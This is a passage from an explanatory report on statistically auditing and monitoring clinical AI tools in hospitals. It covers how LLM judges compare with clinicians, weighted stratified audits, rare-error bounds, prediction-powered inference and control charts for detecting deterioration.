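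That comparison makes VeriFact look better against clinicians than it should. The final labels came from a majority vote, with further review of the hardest cases, so they contain fewer mistakes than any one clinician's labels, and anyone will match them more often than they match a single colleague. If there were only two possible labels and clinicians made mistakes independently, two clinicians who agreed 88.5% of the time would each match the correct label about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. On whole sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, close to VeriFact's result.

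Overall agreement was also high partly because most claims were supported. Among single claims that at least one clinician called not supported, clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way is bound to lower agreement, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, close to zero. A hospital that tests a claim checker against one reviewer's opinion may therefore be testing it against noise on the claims that matter most.

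The check works best on an unedited draft. On summaries that doctors had written, agreement on individual claims was only 79.2%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels, because the doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes. The check would similarly flag a detail that a clinician added because the patient had just mentioned it, and it would raise many more such flags for new patients with short records. Stanford's automated count of unsupported claims in ChatEHR summaries came from this type of check.

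### How LLM judges compare with clinicians

An LLM judge can assess what claim checking leaves out, such as whether an answer is safe or complete. It receives the output, a set of criteria, and sometimes the patient's record or a guideline. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges. In studies that compared them with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely by task. Judges may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first of two options, or text from related models. Hiding the source of each answer and shuffling the order reduce some of these biases.

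In Afrasyab, the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, was far too strict. The study tested whether four language models gave firm diagnoses or treatment advice when they had too little information, and the judge labelled such answers unsafe. Three physicians reviewed 120 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge labelled 44% of them unsafe, while the physicians' majority considered only 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every answer the majority considered unsafe (100% sensitivity), but the majority agreed with only 15% of its flags (the positive predictive value).

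The judge's 44% flag rate is useless as an estimate of the error rate, but its flags worked fairly well for choosing which answers to read. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers would have read about 53 instead of 120 and missed none of the unsafe ones, though there were only 8. In a later set of 72 answers, chosen to include more unsafe ones, the judge flagged all 6 that the majority called unsafe, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity was 61% to 100%.

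The physicians' labels needed checking as well. In a separate set of 90 answers, one physician labeled 87.8% unsafe, after labeling 5.8% unsafe in the first set. This physician gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers and, unlike the other two, didn't mark any as cut off. Afrasyab excluded these labels as unreliable. The set included many answers that GPT-5.4-nano had labeled unsafe and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had labeled safe. The two remaining physicians agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 of these that they could judge.

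The study's main result also depended on which model judged the answers. A prompt that told the models to hold back when information was missing reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and by 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 was. LLM graders at Penda likewise found larger effects than physicians did. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the prompt also reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. Neither judge could detect this, because declining to answer always counted as safe. Another LLM judge scored those diagnoses, and nobody has yet compared its scores with physicians', so the size of the fall is uncertain. Afrasyab wrote the preprint alone, with funding from a company he founded.

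Hussain and colleagues found the opposite fault. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored mental-health chatbot replies for hallucination on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the cut-off at 2, the lowest they tried, it missed 90.7% of the hallucinations that people had identified. GPT-5 missed 85% and o3 missed 92%. Newer models may do better, but among these three a more capable model helped little. The judges were given only the user's message and the reply, so they had no source for checking whether a drug or statistic was invented.

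The automated judges were better at detecting omissions. GPT-4o-mini found two thirds of them, perhaps because the user's message often shows what a reply needs. If someone writes about wanting to hurt themselves, a reply without a crisis line is incomplete, and a judge can detect that without the patient's chart. GPT-5 found slightly more omissions, but only a quarter of its flags were correct.

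Human labels were uncertain here too. The researchers tested 233 people on the same task and kept only the 55 who passed a minimum score. Licensed mental-health providers did worse than members of the public, but there were only nine providers, so that ranking may not mean much.

Hussain and colleagues got better results by asking the language model narrower questions, such as whether the things a reply names seem to be real, and training a conventional classifier on the answers and the human labels. The classifier found 67% of hallucinations, and 77% of its flags were right. About half of the replies in that test contained a hallucination, compared with only 2% in the full dataset. At the 2% rate, the same classifier would flag about a fifth of all replies, and about 6% of its flags would be right.

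Under better conditions, in the study of demanding patients, a panel of LLM judges agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other. The simulated patient pressed for a CT scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advise against, and three LLM judges voted on whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations. The panel's kappa was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, and the kappa between the two physicians was 0.936.

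This task was easier because the scenario had already settled whether the treatment was appropriate, and the conversation showed whether the doctor agreed to it. Afrasyab's judge had to make a clinical judgement about how much information is enough, and Hussain and colleagues' judge had to spot falsehoods from memory. Giving in was also common, occurring in about 45% of the conversations the physicians rated, and a judge's flags are more reliable when errors are common. For example, if a judge catches 95% of wrong outputs and passes 95% of right ones, 94% of its flags will be correct when 45% of outputs are wrong, but only 28% will be correct when 2% are wrong.

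Even in that study, the panel's agreement with the physicians depended on the question. The panel never used the label for a doctor who dodged the request, though the physicians used it for 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations. One of the three judges applied it to 7.4%, but the other two outvoted it every time. Peng and colleagues call this a meaningful limitation of the panel. Majority voting can filter out one judge's mistakes, but it can also discard a correct label that only one judge applied.

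### Measuring a check's own errors

The safest use of an automated check is to decide which outputs people read first. Its flag rate, like the rejection rate, is not an error rate. A hospital has to measure how often the check flags wrong outputs, and how often it flags correct ones, on its own patients. To do this, experts label both flagged and unflagged outputs without knowing which were flagged. Published results can help in choosing a check, but they come from other records and tools. For example, GPT-4o-mini's success at finding hallucinations fell from 9.3% on one set of mental-health conversations to 1.6% on another, with the same method.

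The measurement also goes out of date. If the hospital changes the tool, the judge may score the new model's style differently. GPT-5.4-nano flagged more of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers as unsafe than Claude Sonnet 5 did when each acted as judge, by 54 percentage points, but the gap was under 5 points for Grok 4.3. A hospital that used GPT-5.4-nano as its judge and switched from Gemini to Grok could see its flags fall sharply, and much of the fall would come from the judge. Changing the judge, its instructions or its cut-off can have a similar effect. A new mix of patients matters too, as the different results for common and rare brain bleeds show. Experts need to label a new sample after any of these changes.

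The hospital should therefore store the tool's version and the judge's version, instructions and cut-off with every verdict. Fixing the judge to one version, where the vendor allows it, prevents unnoticed changes. If the judge has to be replaced, staff can first run the old and new judges on the same few hundred outputs. Any difference in flags must then come from the judges, and expert labels on a random sample of those outputs will show which judge is more accurate.

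## Choosing cases for review and estimating the error rate

Experts review outputs to find faults that the hospital can fix and to measure how often the tool is wrong. To find faults, they should read the outputs most likely to be wrong or dangerous, such as those that a check flagged, that a user rejected, or that concern insulin or blood thinners. To measure the error rate, they need an audit sample, a random draw in which every output from the period has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

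### Why finding faults doesn't measure the error rate

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a language model answered 1,664 questions about patients' records, and an automated grader marked 78 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed all 78, along with 38 pairs in which the model had answered one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. This is a sensible way to find out how dangerous the known errors are. But if the grader had wrongly marked 2% of the other 1,586 answers as correct, the oncologist would have seen few of those roughly 32 additional errors.

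Choosing difficult cases distorts the figures too. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), clinicians audited software that matches patients to clinical trials. The researchers picked 32 of 552 patient–trial pairs, eight from each of four groups defined by whether each of two programs agreed with a reference verdict. Both programs agreed with it in 82% of all pairs, but in only 25% of those audited. The researchers chose the pairs to concentrate on likely mistakes, and they note that the result does not estimate how often clinicians would agree overall.

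The same reviewers can find faults and estimate the error rate if the hospital records why it selected each output. Software draws a random audit sample at the end of the month, while complaints and alarming flags go to reviewers as they arrive. Cases from complaints and errors from the audit sample both go on the list of faults to fix, but a case from a complaint counts toward the error rate only if it was also drawn in the sample.

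The estimated error rate covers only outputs that could have been selected for review. If reviewers can't open psychiatric records, for instance, the audit gives no information about psychiatric summaries. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a proposal for monitoring medical language models, includes among its metrics the percentage of factual errors in sampled outputs scored by human experts. Readers need to know how the hospital drew the sample to interpret that percentage.

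### Estimating the rate from two strata

For an audit, the hospital can divide the outputs into groups, called *strata*, and sample each at its own rate, as long as it corrects for the different rates afterwards. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs in a month and a check flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label 200 random flagged outputs and 200 random unflagged ones.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Found wrong | Share wrong | Estimated wrong in the month |
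|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 300 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 64 | | 480 |

Dividing 64 by 400 gives an error rate of 16%, which is far too high because half of the reviewed outputs had a flag, compared with a tenth of all outputs. The correct estimate multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of the month's outputs:

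0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

This amounts to counting each reviewed output once for every output it represents. A flagged output in the sample represents 5 flagged outputs, including itself, and an unflagged one represents 45 unflagged outputs.

The same weights apply to any other figure from the audit. After weighting, the check catches 300 of 480 errors, or 62.5%. The unweighted figure is 94%, because 60 of the 64 errors that reviewers found had a flag. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI that sampled cases by an LLM judge's labels, also uses sampling weights to calculate how well the judge agreed with the experts.

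If *W* is a stratum's share of all outputs, *p* the share of its reviewed outputs that were wrong and *n* the number reviewed, the standard error of the estimate is

√( sum over strata of *W*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

This gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 6.7%. The unflagged stratum accounts for 88% of the variance because each case sampled there counts 45 times. The formula is also rather crude here, since the unflagged figure is based on only four errors. Combining Wilson intervals, which handle small counts better, gives about 3.6% to 7.6%. The share of errors that the check catches is even less certain. The true error rate among unflagged outputs could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, so the check may catch as few as 40% of errors or as many as 86%.

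A weighted audit can substantially change an automated count. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an AI pipeline to search 19,405 research papers for predictive models that use legally regulated kinds of data. A person who could not see the pipeline's labels checked a sample of 1,000 papers. Based on this audit, the study multiplied its main automated counts by 0.415.

All of this assumes that the reviewers are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they are not. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of wrong outputs but also call 2% of right outputs wrong. If the true error rate is 4.8%, they will report about 6.2%, and labelling more outputs will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, 23% of the annotated decisions met a criterion for referral. Random senior review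 of the rest moved 2.0% of decisions across the study's threshold for validity or harm. This correction is small, but it is as large as the error rate among unflagged outputs in the example.

### How to divide the reviews

The hospital can get a more precise estimate from the same 400 reviews by dividing them differently. *Neyman allocation* gives each stratum a number of reviews proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it:

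*n* ∝ *W* · √(*p*(1 − *p*))

A stratum needs more reviews if it is larger or if its outputs are a more even mix of right and wrong. Flagged outputs are more mixed, but there are nine times as many unflagged ones. Multiplying each stratum's share of the outputs by the standard deviation of its right-or-wrong results gives 0.046 for the flagged stratum and 0.126 for the unflagged one, so the best division of 400 reviews is about 107 flagged and 293 unflagged.

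| Division of 400 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly flagged | 350 | 50 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.9 |
| Neyman | 107 | 293 | 1.7 |
| In proportion to size | 40 | 360 | 1.9 |
| Random, ignoring the flags | about 40 | about 360 | 2.1 |

Most reviews for estimating the error rate should therefore be of unflagged outputs. Reviewers may find this tedious, since they will read about 50 unflagged outputs for each error they find. But moving 150 reviews from unflagged to flagged outputs would almost double a hospital's margin of error, even though its reviewers would find more errors.

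Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate, so the hospital has to guess them, perhaps from its last audit. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper on business surveys, proves that precision barely changes near the best division of reviews, so a rough guess is enough. In the example, the margin stays below 1.8 points with anywhere from 60 to 170 flagged reviews.

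A hospital with no earlier audit can begin with a pilot. Choi and colleagues take ten outputs from each stratum, estimate the error rates and divide the remaining reviews accordingly. Ten unflagged outputs will usually contain no errors, which would suggest that the stratum needs no further reviews, so they add half an error and half a correct output to each stratum's pilot count. If the pilot found three errors among the flagged outputs and none among the unflagged, the hospital would review about 85 flagged and 315 unflagged outputs in total, close to the best division.

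Adapting the sample to early results can bias the estimate if the pilot reviews are pooled with the later ones. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested one such design on 19 question-answering systems. For some systems, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 75% of the time. Choi and colleagues avoid the bias by treating the pilot outputs as already counted and using the later reviews to estimate only the rest of the stratum.

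Liu and colleagues also tried using the automatic scores to predict where human verdicts would vary. This halved the mean squared error for one system but increased it by 72% for another. For the second system, the automatic scorer rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that stratum's reviews from 25 to 5, but people had rejected 23% of those answers. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trusted a check that rarely raises a flag and reviewed few of the unflagged outputs.

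They recommend starting by reviewing outputs from each stratum in proportion to its size. Choi and colleagues' results support this when there are several strata and most outputs fall into one or two. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions into strata by the model's reported confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The estimated error rate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each stratum, 2.5 with proportional numbers and 2.4 with the ideal Neyman allocation. A hospital with two strata and a previous audit can reasonably review flagged outputs at a somewhat higher rate.

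Review time may also differ. GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistics office, adds that the number of reviews in each group should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per review. If a flagged output took four times as long to review as an unflagged one, the hospital would halve the ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews.

### Sampling by users' responses

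The hospital can also use rejections, acceptances and skips as strata. Suppose that in the month when users rejected 1,150 of 10,000 outputs, they accepted 3,000 and skipped 5,850. Reviewers label one in ten of the rejected outputs and one in thirty of the others.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,150 | 115 | 20 | 200 |
| Accepted | 3,000 | 100 | 4 | 120 |
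| Skipped | 5,850 | 195 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 410 | 30 | 500 |

The error rate is 5%. The audit also provides estimates of *d* and *f*, which cannot be calculated from the rejection rate alone. Users rejected 200 of 500 wrong outputs, so *d* is 40%, and 950 of 9,500 right ones, so *f* is 10%. The estimate of *f* is accurate to within about one percentage point. The estimate of *d* is less certain because it depends on the ten errors that reviewers found among outputs users had not rejected. The true value could be anywhere from about 27% to 58%.

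A hospital can use these figures to see how much its clinicians notice. If *d* is low for discharge summaries and high for drafted messages, the summaries need more safeguards, such as a required second check of the medication list.

Combining the automated check's flags with users' responses makes six strata. The most interesting contains outputs that the check passed and the user accepted, because nobody would otherwise have a reason to look at them. Dividing further soon makes the estimate less accurate. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 reviews spread over 40 strata left 30 strata with only two reviews each, and halving the number of strata gave a more accurate estimate.

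### Rare errors that could cause serious harm

If a tool's overall error rate is 4.8%, most of those errors may be wrong dates and clumsy omissions. The hospital also wants to know how often the tool makes an error that could kill someone, but a typical audit may contain none.

If a fraction *p* of outputs contain such an error, the chance of finding none in *n* random reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers find none, the upper end of the 95% interval for *p* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

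| Random reviews with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, a tool that produces 10,000 outputs a month could still be making up to 100 potentially fatal errors a month. Penda's audit of its early AI Consult found no unsafe responses among 99, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews with no errors found, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. These limits are calculated by dividing 3 by the number of reviews, which gives 95% confidence. Replacing the 3 with 2.3 gives 90% confidence, and 4.6 gives 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this adjustable version for small studies in which no harm occurred.

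The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers miss a third of serious errors, 300 reviews that find none rule out only serious error rates above 1.5%.

Often the count won't be zero. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, rates above 2.4 per 1,000 could be ruled out. But it expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size, so it added comparison groups. Doctors also leave dangerous mistakes in summaries they write themselves, and a hospital could review some of those to see whether the tool makes more.

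Comparisons between rare events need even larger samples. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers cases in which a clinician and a language model are both wrong. If clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Suppose a hospital will deploy the model only if an audit shows that the true rate of shared errors is less than 1.2 times this expected rate. Even if the errors are independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would show this only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases would show it 60% of the time.

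Few hospitals can review 3,000 random outputs a month, but they can combine the results of successive audits if neither the tool nor its use has changed much. They can also put the highest-risk outputs in a separate stratum and review every one. If 500 summaries a month mention blood thinners, insulin or opioids, one reviewer would need about 83 hours to read them all. That stratum would then have no sampling error, but the rule of three would still apply to serious errors elsewhere.

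Complaints and incident reports can still reveal such errors, but they don't show how common the errors are. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on medicines likewise advises companies not to calculate how often a side effect occurs from spontaneous reports, and to apply the rule of three to the patients they studied.

### Small groups of patients

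An average error rate across all patients can hide a higher rate in a small group. Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 outputs concern patients on dialysis. A random sample of 400 will include about eight of them, and if all eight are right, the error rate for dialysis patients could still be as high as 31%.

The hospital can make dialysis patients a separate stratum and review more of their outputs. To estimate an error rate of around 10% to within 5 points, reviewers would have to read about 82 of the 200 outputs. The group keeps its true weight of 2% in the overall error rate, so the extra reviews don't bias that rate, but they leave less reviewer time for other patients. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of course notes, recommends sampling equal numbers from each group for comparing groups, but notes that this makes the overall estimate less precise. Combining several months of audits can also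 provide enough cases.

Another method takes less work because it reuses results from other patients. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* uses it to estimate error rates for individual AI systems, although its audit did not sample by system. It multiplies the share of wrong cases in each stratum, measured across all systems, by the number of cases each system has in that stratum. For dialysis patients with 40 flagged outputs out of 200, the method would estimate an error rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%.

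This assumes that a flag means the same thing for dialysis patients as for everyone else, which is doubtful if the check is poor at judging kidney doses. The paper reports such figures only if a statistical test finds no difference between kinds of system within any stratum. But it applies the test to strata with as few as six sampled cases, which is too few to detect any but very large differences.

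### Several outputs from one patient or clinician

Errors tend to cluster. If a patient's record contains a false penicillin allergy, each of ten daily summaries may repeat it. Reviewing all ten gives the hospital much less information than reviewing summaries of ten different patients.

When reviewers pick a few clinicians and read many outputs from each, they should multiply the usual variance by

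1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

where *m* is the number of outputs per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike outputs from the same clinician are. With 40 clinicians, ten outputs each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 400 reviews are then worth about 210 independent ones, and the margin around an error rate of 5% widens from 2.1 to 2.9 points.

A hospital can mostly avoid this by drawing individual outputs at random from the whole month's log. The ordinary formula then works for that month, even if some patients appear twice. It still understates the uncertainty about future months, because next month's patients will have different errors in their records.

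For complicated designs, software can estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing artificial samples from the real one and recalculating the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* resamples the unit that matches the evaluation's design. A hospital that sampled clinicians would therefore redraw clinicians, keeping each one's reviewed outputs together.

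### Prediction-powered inference

Stratification uses an automated check to decide which outputs people review. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) also uses the check's verdicts in the calculation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average automated score over all outputs and correct it with the expert labels:

error rate = average automated score over all outputs + average of (expert label − automated score) in the audit sample

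A label is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If the check is too strict, the average difference in the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula, known as the difference estimator. It works well when the differences between labels and scores vary less than the labels do.

Suppose the hospital draws 400 outputs at random, ignoring the flags. By chance, the sample contains 48 flagged outputs instead of the expected 40. Experts find 14 errors among these and 7 among the 352 unflagged ones. The experts' labels alone give 21/400, or 5.25%. PPI gives

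10% + (21 − 48)/400 = 3.25%

The true rate in this example is 4.8%, so the correction is too large. The sample has eight too many flags, and the formula in effect subtracts eight errors, although fewer than a third of flagged outputs are wrong. With this check, plain PPI has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the expert labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much to trust the check. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as the experts' average plus an adjustment, which here becomes

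5.25% + *λ* · (10% − 12%)

The check flagged 10% of all outputs and 12% of those in the sample. When *λ* is 0, the hospital ignores the check, and when it is 1, the result is plain PPI. The best value here is about 0.27, the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged outputs in the sample. Using this value gives an estimated error rate of 4.7%.

The gain depends on the correlation *ρ* between the automated scores and the expert labels. If the check has scored every output and *λ* is well chosen, *n* labels are worth about *n*/(1 − *ρ*²):

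| Correlation | What 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.39 (the check in the example) | 473 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

The automated check in the example catches nearly two thirds of errors, but most of its flags are false, so its correlation with the labels is only 0.39. PPI++ therefore saves the hospital the equivalent of 73 reviews. Martinon and colleagues found larger gains in a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, where 500 labeled outputs and 1,000 with only an automated score were equivalent to about 1,100 labeled outputs. They provide a free software library for these calculations. Their opening example is a clinical decision-support agent, but their tests used no hospital data.

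PPI adds little if the hospital has already used the same scores to form strata. With a yes-or-no flag, PPI++ and stratum weights give the same 4.7%. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on finer scores, which they used to divide the outputs into ten strata. In their three sets of human preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the strata. With the strata, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5% across all their main tests. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the methods by correcting each stratum separately, which helps when the judge is much more accurate on some kinds of output than others.

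A small sample is another reason for caution. PPI++ is never worse than expert labels alone when the number of labels is very large. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that with a limited number, it is better only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels. Martinon and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum for the usual intervals. That is too few for a stratum with an error rate of 2%, because 50 outputs will contain no errors about a third of the time, and the estimated uncertainty for that stratum will then be zero. Their simulation used an average of 55%, where this problem doesn't arise.

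### Correcting an LLM judge

A hospital could instead use its expert labels to measure an LLM judge's error rates, have the judge grade every output, and correct the resulting estimate of the clinical AI's error rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that this estimate can be more precise than one based on human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. It also proposes a way to divide the labels between outputs that are actually right and those that are wrong, since the judge's error rate must be measured separately on each.

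Choi and colleagues tested how often model judges are accurate enough to reduce the number of human labels needed. Eight models answered thousands of exam questions, and each then judged the others' answers, making 56 pairs. Correcting the judge would have taken fewer human labels than auditing a random sample in only 6 pairs, and the best pair would have needed about 31% fewer. On a second set of questions, which included images, no pair would have reduced the number of labels. Even a judge with high accuracy could increase the labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. Because GPT-5.5 was usually right, a judge could have high overall accuracy while accepting many of its wrong answers.

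These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and a judge may do better or worse on clinical summaries. The calculation also favours the judge because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong outputs to measure how many the judge passes. For the check in the main example, the calculation suggests that the hospital would need more than five times as many labels as for a random audit. But if the hospital uses the same check to divide outputs into two strata, 400 reviews estimate the error rate about as precisely as 620 random ones.

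*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. A hospital confident of such limits might need fewer labels, but it would have to justify those limits with evidence from its own outputs.

Reusing one set of labels for several models is riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, LLM judges graded biology answers from two models. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. With shared calibration labels, one corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A hospital comparing its current tool with a proposed replacement should therefore have experts label a random sample of outputs from each.

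## Detecting deterioration and deciding when to act

A tool's estimated error rate will vary from one audit to the next, even if the tool hasn't changed, because reviewers sample different outputs. The hospital needs a rule for telling real deterioration from chance, and it needs to decide beforehand who will act on an alarm.

### Control charts

A control chart plots an estimate over time against a limit that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the usual formula:

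upper limit = *μ*₀ + 3*σ*₀

Here *μ*₀ is the normal value and *σ*₀ its standard deviation. Suppose reviewers label 100 random outputs a week and the usual error rate is 5%. The standard error of one week's estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points, which puts the limit at about 11.5%, so 12 or more wrong outputs in a week trigger an alarm. If the error rate stays at 5%, chance alone will trigger an alarm about once every four and a half years.

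If the error rate doubles to 10%, reviewers will typically find about ten wrong outputs a week, which is below the limit of 12. They will reach the limit in only about 30% of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm is nearly three and a half weeks. A tool that produces 2,500 outputs a week would make about 420 extra errors in that time. Lowering the limit to 10 would raise an alarm in 55% of weeks after a doubling, but would also cause one or two false alarms a year.

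The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − *μ*₀) − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the running total, *x*ₜ is the number of wrong outputs found this week, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. With *μ*₀ at 5 and *k* at 2, the total rises in any week with more than 7 wrong outputs and falls in any week with fewer, but never drops below zero. Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at 6:

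| Week | Wrong outputs in 100 | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | +2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have crossed the limit of 12. The two charts raise false alarms about equally often, but the CUSUM is faster at detecting small and moderate rises:

| True error rate | Average wait, limit of 12 in one week | Average wait, CUSUM |
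|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 234 weeks | 229 weeks |
| 7.5% | 14 weeks | 7.6 weeks |
| 10% | 3.4 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 15% | 1.2 weeks | 1.3 weeks |

A hospital can run both charts on the same labels, but will get somewhat more false alarms. Dolin and colleagues also describe a chart that plots an average of all weeks so far, weighted toward recent ones, which works well for detecting gradual changes.

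### Looking at the data repeatedly

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone looks at the data once. If a hospital tests each week's sample at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each week is better, but still gives a false alarm in roughly one year out of three.

A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the data. One version compares the probability of the labels at a 10% error rate with their probability at 5%. Each wrong output adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a score, and each right output subtracts 0.054. The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 3.0, which means the labels are 20 times as probable at 10% as at 5%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the score will ever reach 3.0 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the hospital checks. If the rate is 10% from the start, an alarm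 takes about two and a half weeks on average.

The drawback of a sequential test is that its score keeps falling while the tool works well. After ten normal weeks the score will be around −17, and a doubling of the error rate would then take about ten more weeks to raise an alarm. The CUSUM is nearly the same calculation, but its total cannot fall below zero, so it responds quickly to a late change. However, it will eventually raise a false alarm. A sequential test therefore suits a question with a definite starting point, such as whether a new version is worse than the old one, and a CUSUM suits monitoring with no planned end.

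Running many charts creates a similar problem. If twenty departments each have a chart with a limit of 12, the charts together will raise a false alarm about every twelve weeks. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once.

### Baselines and fixed limits

Dolin and colleagues propose two separate hypothesis tests for deterioration. The first asks whether performance has fallen from its original level by more than a tolerable margin, and the second asks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. A hospital has reason to use both. If each of four updates adds two percentage points to the error rate, and the hospital resets its baseline after every update, no increase will exceed a three-point margin, but the error rate would eventually exceed a fixed maximum of 10%.

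The paper recommends the first test for showing that performance has held up. But both tests start from the assumption that the tool is acceptable, so a lack of alarms may only mean that there were too few labels. With 100 reviews, at least 16 outputs must be wrong to reject the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. A tool with a true error rate of 15% would pass that test 57% of the time.

The paper's proposed workflow also tests for changes in the data first, and tests performance only if it detects one. This reduces the number of labels needed, but it could miss a fault in a vendor's update, since the patients and their diagnoses may stay the same while the model gets worse. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models and leave language models for later work. But the control charts work the same way for summaries once experts have labelled a random sample of them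 as right or wrong.

The hospital also has to choose a measure that matters in practice. IHI describes a model for predicting heart failure readmissions that met the usual standard for ranking patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. A model can also keep ranking patients as well as before while its predicted risks become too high or too low. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 earlier reviews, cites a finding that researchers report this shift in predicted risks more often than a loss of ranking ability.

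### User responses as a trigger for review

Although rejections and skips can't measure accuracy, a sudden rise in either is a good reason for experts to review the outputs concerned, as it was with the faulty antidepressant alert. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because users may have stopped reading the outputs or the software may have stopped displaying them.

The hospital should track responses separately for each department and model version. If a department with 5% of the outputs doubles its rejection rate from 12% to 24%, the hospital's overall rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. The hospital should base the limits on how much the rate varied in earlier months. The formula for random samples would set them too tight, because one irritated clinician can reject dozens of outputs in a day.

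The hospital's monthly report can list such a change as the reason for a review, alongside the reviewers' findings, but it should not present the rejection rate as a measure of accuracy. IHI likewise treats user adoption and statistical performance as separate things to monitor.

### One spike with three possible causes

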